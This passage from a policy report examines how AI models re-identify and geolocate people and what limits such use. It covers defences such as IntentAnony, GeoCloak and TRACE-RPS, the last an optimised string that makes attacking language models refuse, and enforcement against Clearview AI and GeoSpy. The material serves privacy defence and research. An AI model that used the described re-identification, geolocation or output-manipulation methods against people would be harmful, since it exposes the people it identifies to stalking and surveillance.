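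Removing sensitive places also leaves most of a person's movements in the data. De Montjoye and colleagues showed that a few places and times are enough to single out most people, and those places need not be sensitive. A home and a workplace are often enough. The orders therefore do more to prevent buyers from learning about someone's abortion or religion than to prevent them from identifying the phone's owner.

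The Justice Department's bulk-data rule, in force since April 2025, applies to the whole industry. It prohibits or restricts deals that would give access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or to people and companies tied to them. The thresholds include precise locations for more than 1,000 devices, biometric identifiers for more than 1,000 people and health data for more than 10,000 people.

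The rule applies even if the seller has anonymised, de-identified or encrypted the data, so officials don't have to decide whether a buyer could identify anyone. European courts have dealt with that question for a decade, and the answer changes as models improve. The rule does not stop an American broker from selling the same file to an American stalker, but legislators could use the same approach for domestic sales. The rule also excludes data that anyone can get from open websites, such as public forum posts.

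### Copies that already exist

None of these measures can retrieve data that someone has already copied. The Commission required Gravy Analytics to delete its historical location data, but in January 2025 hackers posted a sample of data stolen from the company, containing millions of location points. The details of 533 million Facebook users have been free online since 2021. Volunteers share archives of Reddit posts going back to 2005, including some that their writers later deleted.

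An attacker can keep an archive and search it again whenever a better model appears. Some of the information goes out of date as people move house and change jobs, but a birthplace, a former school or a rare illness remains a useful clue. New limits on data mostly protect what people write from now on, so they will take years to have their full effect.

### Testing data before release

Anyone who publishes interviews or research data should assume that the copies are permanent. Removing names is no longer an adequate check, as outsiders showed by identifying people in Anthropic's redacted interviews. A publisher can run a better test than those outsiders could, because it knows who the participants are:

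1. Decide in advance who might try to identify participants and how many identifications would be too many. At a minimum, consider a stranger with web search and a colleague with a staff list.
2. Give a current model the exact file intended for publication, and let it attack with web search and then with a list of candidates.
3. Count the people it names correctly and the people it names wrongly.
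4. Remove or generalise the clues it used.
5. Repeat the attack with a stronger model. If it still identifies too many people, redact further or allow access only under supervision.

The second step specifies the exact file because redactions can fail. Lambeth council, for example, sent a father a file whose redactions he could remove. The third step counts wrong names because a stranger may suffer for something a participant said.

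For the fourth step, the publisher should ask the attacking model to explain its guesses. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such explanations help a second model rewrite text. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly inferred 27% of personal attributes from the rewritten text when the rewriting model had received the attacker's reasoning and a list of the most revealing words, and 37% when it had received neither.

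A good result on a sample can be misleading. If the model identifies none of 100 randomly chosen participants, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 37 people in a collection of 1,250. Testing every transcript is safer when the collection is small enough.

The fifth step matters because small models may reach the general ability of today's frontier models in one to two years. An attack with a small model shows what someone can do at home now, while an attack with the strongest available model gives some idea of what they will be able to do later. Even if these attacks fail, some risk remains because nobody can test with future models.

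The publisher can avoid disclosing the transcripts to a chatbot company by running the first rounds on its own computers with an open-weight model, but the web searches may still reveal participants' details.

### Rewriting text

People can also try to protect themselves before they post. Lermen and colleagues suggest asking whether a team of smart investigators could work out who wrote the posts. Starting a new account now and then may help, since their re-identification method found people more easily when they had written more. But it also matched the two halves of many Reddit histories that the researchers had split, so a new account might still be linked to an old one.

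Software can remove clues that a writer overlooks. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentAnony, a tool that tries to keep the details a post needs for its purpose and blur the rest. In a post asking for advice about a job, for example, it can keep the job and remove hints about the town. The table compares IntentAnony with other methods on two sets of Reddit-style posts. "Inferred" is the share of attributes that a strong model still guessed correctly, and "meaning" scores how much of the original sense survived.

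| Method | Inferred, first set | Meaning, first set | Inferred, second set | Meaning, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 65% | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | 61% | 94% | 58% | 85% |
| Masking names, places and similar details | 41% | 79% | 50% | 73% |
| Rewriting against an attacking model | 37% | 83% | 33% | 85% |
| IntentAnony | 35% | 96% | 41% | 98% |

Ordinary paraphrasing barely helped because it left the facts in the text. IntentAnony preserved meaning best, but the older method of rewriting against an attacking model gave better protection on the second set.

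The effect also varied widely between attributes. On the first set, IntentAnony reduced correct guesses of location from 59% to 10% but had no effect on guesses of income. This is fairly encouraging for preventing re-identification, since knowing a person's town narrows the search far more than knowing their income bracket. However, neither Shen and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested whether an attacker could still name the writer, and rewriting a new post does not remove information from older ones.

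### Blocking the attacking model

In February 2026 Yan and colleagues reported much larger reductions with a two-part defence called TRACE-RPS. TRACE rewrites the text, and RPS adds a short string of characters designed to make the attacking model refuse. A program tries up to 10,000 variations of the string, keeping changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I" and continue with a word such as "cannot".

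On four open-weight models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the combination cut accuracy from around 50% to below 5%. Most of this drop came from the added string. With rewriting alone, Llama 2 7B was still 20% to 22% accurate on the first dataset. If an attacker guessed whenever the model refused, the share of correct answers would rise to between 13% and 16%.

The protection is weaker than this result suggests, because the researchers tuned the string on the same models they then attacked, and those models are now old. A string tuned on three Llama models also worked on two smaller Llama models, but this is little evidence that it would work on the newest models from other developers. RPS didn't work well on Qwen2.5-7B, which kept answering, so the researchers used a different string that pushed the model towards wrong answers. For closed models they could only rewrite the text, and GPT-4o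 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still inferred 24% to 42% of attributes.

An attacker who notices the string can delete it. The string may also fail against a model modified to remove its refusals, although the study did not test one. Rewriting the text is more dependable because it removes details, such as the name of a town, so later models can't read them either.

### Editing photos

Photo defences differ in the same way. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes or changes clues to where a photo was taken. One model looks for clues and guesses the location. Another erases a sign, replaces its text or swaps an object for one from a nearby country. The system repeats these steps until the first model gets the country wrong, and reverses any edit that changes the picture too much. It can also add faint noise that disrupts how models process the image.

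The researchers started with 1,779 photos, removed those dominated by a famous landmark, and tested GeoCloak on the rest against eleven combinations of model and method. The table shows how often attackers named the right city.

| Attacker | Original photo | Edited photo |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eleven | 41.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| GeoVista, with 7 billion parameters | 35.2% | 11.1% |
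| Average of five models warned about possible edits | 41.6% | 15.9% |

Most of these attackers used models that were not used in the editing, so the protection seems to extend to other models. Most of the protection comes from the edits. On one set of photos, edits alone cut accuracy from 24.1% to 5.1%, while noise alone cut it to 15.4%. Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on edited photos raised its accuracy from 6.4% to 11.3%, still below the 24.5% it had scored on the originals.

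Two people who compared 100 photos with their edited versions rated GeoCloak's quality 4.43 out of 5 on average. The edited photos look natural but are no longer accurate. In one case the system replaced a Moroccan-style sofa. Such a change may not matter in a holiday picture, but it would make a photo useless as evidence of an atrocity or as an advertisement for a flat. Editing one photo typically took 8.3 minutes and cost 32 cents.

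*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in September, describes a method for misleading geolocation models while leaving a photo's visible content almost unchanged. The method partly rebuilds the photo with a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in steps. At each step, it adjusts the image slightly so that a separate geolocation model associates it with a false location. Reviewers rated the results above 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness and similarity to the original.

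The method reduced the share of photos that five commercial models placed within 1 km of their true location to below 5%. But the models still placed between 18% and 46% of everyday photos within 25 km, so the method may hide someone's street without hiding their city. The protection can also be partly removed. On a small set of especially vulnerable photos, Claude Opus 4.5 placed no protected photos within 1 km. After the researchers applied a standard program for removing such changes, the model placed 13% of them within 1 km, compared with 20% of unprotected photos put through the same program.

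Wang and colleagues tested no open-weight models because, they said, these could not locate photos precisely. GeoVista's results make that a poor reason, and the method's effect on small models is unknown. Any defence that leaves the clues in the picture may also fail against future models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that people who alter their photos to defeat face recognition can't update the copies others have saved, while an attacker can wait for a better model. Likewise, a better model may later read a street sign that today's models misread.

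Open-weight models make these defences more private. GeoCloak requires the location of a photo, so anyone who uses it through a commercial service reveals that location to the company. Wu and colleagues also built a version from two open-weight models. It reduced city accuracy from 24.1% to 7.4%, while the version that used Google's models reduced it to 4.0%. The model that plans the edits has 35 billion parameters and can fit on one gaming card after quantisation. The diffusion method needs less than 3 gigabytes of graphics memory and took about two minutes per photo on a gaming card, so a person in hiding could use it without showing the original photo to anyone.

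## Detecting breaches and enforcing the rules

The main objection to rules about data and conduct is that people can break them privately by running a model at home. A man looking for a woman in hiding gets the same privacy that she has when she edits her photos, because no chatbot company has a record of his requests that it could give to the police. If a court has ordered him to stay away from a former partner, he can break the order by working out where she lives without anyone knowing until he arrives at her door.

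Looking for the model itself would not help much, because from outside a user's home, a graphics card running a language model looks much like one running a video game. A government could require operating systems to report which models people use, but this would put everyone's computer under surveillance.

### Where the traces are

The inference may leave no trace outside the computer that runs the model, but the steps before and after it often do. For example, a platform can notice someone copying thousands of people's posts, but not a stalker who reads only one woman's posts.

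Search companies receive the queries that a tool like GeoVista sends. A series of queries about a shop sign, a street and then a woman's name could be strong evidence against a stalker, but the search company has no reason to pick it out from millions of others. Buying a people-search report, subscribing to a face-search site or renting a larger model also leaves payment records. Police can request all these records once they have a suspect, if the companies still have them.

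Advertising is easier to detect because sellers have to let customers find the product. A regulator can search app stores for tools that promise to identify the person behind an anonymous account or find the street where a woman lives, then buy one and test it.

Most cases against individuals will probably begin when the victim sees a post about her or receives a harassing message. Police can then search the suspect's computer for her photos, his search history and any requests that the model's software saved. If he has deleted all of this, his messages might still show that he was looking for her, even if nobody can show how he found her.

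Organisations leave more evidence than individuals do. If a hospital dismisses a nurse for a complaint she wrote anonymously, she can challenge the dismissal and ask how her manager knew she wrote it. A company that sells inferences about people's illnesses has customers and invoices, and its employees may report it. Data-protection law also requires the company to be able to show that it complied, so a regulator can demand its records without first proving a breach.

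No enforcement measure is likely to find a person who identifies someone and does nothing with the answer. Only limits on the data could have prevented the identification.

### What Clearview AI built

Clearview AI, which regulators had no trouble finding, is the best test of existing law. Its service identifies strangers from photos of their faces. Face matching doesn't need a large model, and Clearview's main asset is its collection of face photos.

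Judge Hamilton's (2026) opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *In re Clearview AI* describes how Clearview's service works. The company copies photos from public websites, measures the faces in them and links each face to the page where it appeared. A customer who uploads a photo of a stranger gets other pictures of that person with links to their sources, which can reveal the person's name, relationships, religion or politics. Early customers included private companies, and noyb names Walmart and Bank of America. The New York Times exposed the business in January 2020.

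### The European fines

Six European regulators ruled against Clearview between 2022 and 2024.

| Country | Decision | Fine or penalty | Main order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting and delete |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Stop collecting and delete |
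| Austria | May 2023 | None | Erase one complainant's data |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | End the violations |

Four EU countries fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company has not paid.

The orders seem to have achieved little more. France gave Clearview two months to comply and prove it. The company sent no proof, so the French regulator added the €5.2 million penalty in April 2023, according to a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website (*Facial recognition*, 2023). No regulator appears to have confirmed that Clearview deleted the data from that regulator's country. The database reportedly held over 30 billion facial images in May 2023, when Austria issued its decision, and noyb reports that the company now claims more than 60 billion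 photos.

Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* quotes Clearview's chief legal officer as calling the Dutch decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable". Clearview can no longer contest the decision's lawfulness in the Netherlands because it did not object in time. The decision has been unenforceable so far, as the company has no office in the EU and American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. heise online's *Clearview* adds that, because the company has no EU office, each national regulator can fine it only on behalf of people in that regulator's country, so several regulators had to investigate the same database.

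Regulators and campaigners have therefore looked for people they can penalise. The Dutch regulator warned that Dutch organisations using Clearview could expect large fines, and began examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview with Austrian prosecutors (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties, and Austria's can include prison. An executive who never visits Europe might ignore a criminal case too, but it would at least make travel riskier.

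### The British case

Clearview appealed only in Britain. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the British regulator, the ICO, had no power to issue its fine and deletion order. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, and in December Clearview received permission to appeal again (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

The Court of Appeal heard the case over three days from 19 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute, relying on a written argument by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO. The GDPR covers a company based abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone or that its processing relates to monitoring by its customers.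 It also argues that the law does not cover services to foreign governments in any case.

Privacy International replies that Clearview, as a private company, cannot claim an immunity that belongs to governments. This seems the stronger argument, because the opposing one would let any company with a database of faces escape data-protection law by selling to a foreign police force.

A ruling against Clearview would still not settle whether it has to pay the fine. The Upper Tribunal decided only that the ICO had jurisdiction, and left the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law (RPC, *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, 2026). If the ICO wins there too, it would have to collect the fine from an American company. The deletion order may matter more than the fine, since Clearview argues that deleting the data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview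 AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

### The Illinois cases

Private lawsuits in the United States changed Clearview's conduct more than the European fines did. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting measurements of someone's face. It also lets individuals sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

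The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under this law and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law, and requires an opt-out programme for Illinois residents. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. When some other states passed biometric-privacy laws, Clearview extended its opt-out to them or stopped doing business there.

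A separate group of class actions sought money for everyone in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the two sides agreed to a settlement that would give the class the value of a 23% stake in the company if it went public or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The trial court accepted an estimate that the company was worth $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth about $51.75 million.

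Two class members objected that their payment would depend on the growth of the business they wanted to stop. The appeals court saw no inherent problem with that, or with the lack of new limits on the business. But it overturned the settlement in July 2026 because each Illinois resident would receive ten shares of the fund and people in most other states only one, and nobody had represented the second group separately in the negotiations. The case has returned to the trial court. The settlement called for the lawyers and the class to be paid at the same time, so the class has not been paid.

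Suing also achieves less against a company with little money. If 225,000 claimants each won $1,000 from Clearview, it would owe $225 million, its entire estimated value. The mediator, a retired judge, believed the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. By contrast, Facebook settled a claim under the same Illinois law for $650 million, and Google settled one for $100 million.

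Clearview is still in business. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reported in September that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. According to Lacsina, in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, the company is also testing a tool that uses a face match to search for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and social accounts. If the tool works, it would combine face recognition with the re-identification and profiling that language models make easier.

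Clearview's history suggests that a foreign regulator has little power over a company with no local assets, however large the fine. A private right to sue works better where the company does business, and can stop some uses even when the company can't pay. Compensation may also be easier to collect abroad than a fine, because the American rule against enforcing foreign penalties does not normally cover compensation. By contrast, police can easily arrest a stalker once they know what he has done, but they may never find out.

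### GeoSpy

GeoSpy, a commercial service that works out where photos were taken, closed to the public without any fine or court order. According to Silverman (2025) in *AI-enabled geolocation*, it began as a side project by Daniel Heinen, an AI engineer, and his twin brothers. Their company, Graylark Technologies, had let anyone use it.

The original report, 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* (January 2025), found that members of the public had used GeoSpy for months and that some had asked for help stalking specific women. The founder had pushed back aggressively against these requests. GeoSpy closed public access after 404 Media contacted him for comment.

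The company gives a different reason. In an August 2025 post, GeoSpy (2025) said it had ended the public service early that year to focus on police and government work. At its peak, the service had 2 million free users and handled about 120,000 searches a day. The order of events suggests that press attention at least affected the timing. But a police officer in Los Angeles had already asked the company for a licence in October 2024, so both accounts may be true.

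GeoSpy's operator could end public access because every search went through its servers, which is not true of a downloaded model. Development continued after the closure. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reports that police can sometimes use GeoSpy to find the exact address where someone took a photo, even an indoor photo with no view of the street.

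### Calculating deterrence

A simple model of deterrence compares what someone gains by breaking a rule with the penalty they expect. For a fine, the expected penalty is:

expected penalty = fine × chance of detection × chance of a fine after detection × chance of collecting it

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the fine is €1 million, and a regulator detects 10% of breaches, fines 40% of the companies it detects, and collects half of those fines. The chance that a company in breach pays the fine is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 2%, so the expected penalty is €20,000. A company that cares only about money would break the rule whenever it expected to gain more than that.

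Now suppose a company expects to gain €100,000 by profiling 2,000 people and selling the results. Three other measures could change its decision:

- Platforms have to report suspected bulk scraping, which raises the chance of detection from 10% to 30%.
- Payment and hosting companies become liable if they keep serving a seller after a warning. They cut the company off early, which halves its gain.
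- The people profiled can sue for €1,000 each, with a 5% chance that they all win and collect.

| Measures in force | Expected penalty | Expected gain | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | €20,000 | €100,000 | No |
| Fine and platform reports | €60,000 | €100,000 | No |
| Fine and service-provider liability | €20,000 | €50,000 | No |
| Fine, platform reports and service-provider liability | €60,000 | €50,000 | Yes |
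| Fine and private suits | €120,000 | €100,000 | Yes |

Private suits have the largest effect here because damages rise with the number of victims. But if the company has only €300,000, neither a regulator nor a court can collect more than that. The expected fine falls to €6,000 and expected damages to €15,000, so the company goes ahead. A larger fine makes no difference to a company that can't pay it, or to one beyond the regulator's reach, where there is no chance of collecting it. Service-provider liability still works in both cases if the seller depends on a payment company that the law can reach.

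Each measure has drawbacks. A payment company that fears liability may drop a legitimate investigator as well as a stalking app, so the duty should begin only after a specific, credible warning. Large statutory damages can also threaten businesses that caused little harm. White Castle, a restaurant chain that scanned its employees' fingerprints, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion under the Illinois law if every scan counted as a separate violation. Illinois amended the law in 2024 so that each person can normally recover only once.

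In Europe, the GDPR already lets people claim compensation, but small claims are often not worth bringing. Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims* describes a UK Supreme Court case, heard in October 2026, about whether modest distress from a data breach can justify compensation. Lawyers told Law360 that the case could make mass claims possible again. People would still have to find out what happened before they could sue.

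The calculation works poorly for a stalker, who isn't trying to make money and may not weigh the risks. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the sentence does. Against private individuals, a legislature would probably gain more by helping police examine computers and respond quickly to threats than by adding years to the maximum sentence.

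### What regulators can handle

The chance of detection depends partly on how many cases a regulator can investigate. Austria's data-protection authority, which enforces the GDPR for the whole country, has about 70 employees. The law firm CMS puts the authority's budget at €6.1 million in 2025 and €5.9 million in 2026, with the 2026 figure equal to about 64 cents per resident.

If the Austrian authority assigned ten people to inference cases, each working 1,600 hours a year, and examining a company's computers and records took 200 hours, they could complete 80 investigations a year. That might be enough to discourage data brokers and the sellers of unmasking tools, but far too few to check what private individuals do at home. A 2024 study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, based on interviews with staff from all 27 national authorities, found that a lack of resources was widespread.

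Cases can also last for years. The ICO fined Clearview in May 2022, and four and a half years later the courts were still deciding whether it had the power to do so. The ICO has since settled with Advanced and Capita. The law firm Slaughter and May is not surprised that the regulator wants to avoid appeals that use so many resources. Settling frees staff for other investigations but produces fewer rulings on what the law requires. A company that refuses to settle can still occupy a regulator for years.

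Regulators also need technical staff who can run a model on a company's data and check whether it produces the inferences the company sells. Small open-weight models make this testing cheaper because the regulator can download the same model and run it on its own computers. Smaller authorities could share a laboratory for these tests, which would also avoid duplicate investigations of the same software in different countries.

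### Police and security services

State use is a separate problem because many of these rules exempt it. In the EU, police investigating crimes are covered by a separate directive instead of the GDPR, and it allows them to process sensitive data, such as biometrics, when strictly necessary and with safeguards. National security falls outside EU law, and the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. In the United States, the Illinois biometric law excludes government agencies and contractors working for them, and California's Consumer Privacy Act covers only businesses. Clearview could therefore keep its police customers after the ACLU settlement.

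Police who are exempt from one law may still have to follow another. In 2021 Sweden's data-protection regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. The regulator did not need Clearview's cooperation, since the police were in Sweden and had to answer its questions. Rules on a government's own agencies can therefore be easier to enforce than rules on their foreign suppliers, but the legislature must be willing to write them.

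The trial court in the Illinois class action noted that police use of Clearview's database had helped to solve crimes and clear people who were wrongly accused. But such tools also allow mass surveillance. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, distinguishes between locating a photo that is evidence of a serious crime and building a database about people nobody suspects. According to heise online's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*, he also fears that officers could arrest bystanders if GeoSpy gives the wrong location.

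The public learned about some of these purchases only from official records. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* (2026) confirmed from police emails, obtained through public-records requests, that agencies in Miami-Dade and Los Angeles had bought access. If a police force downloads a free model instead, there is no supplier, contract or invoice for a journalist to find.

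Legislators can replace that missing record by requiring police to log each search. The log could include the case number, the reason, the material searched, the model used, the result and any independent evidence that confirmed it. An outside inspector could then check a sample, and a defendant could learn that an investigation began with a model's prediction. Police could still break the rule by running a model on a personal laptop, but an officer who did so would risk losing the case and being fired.
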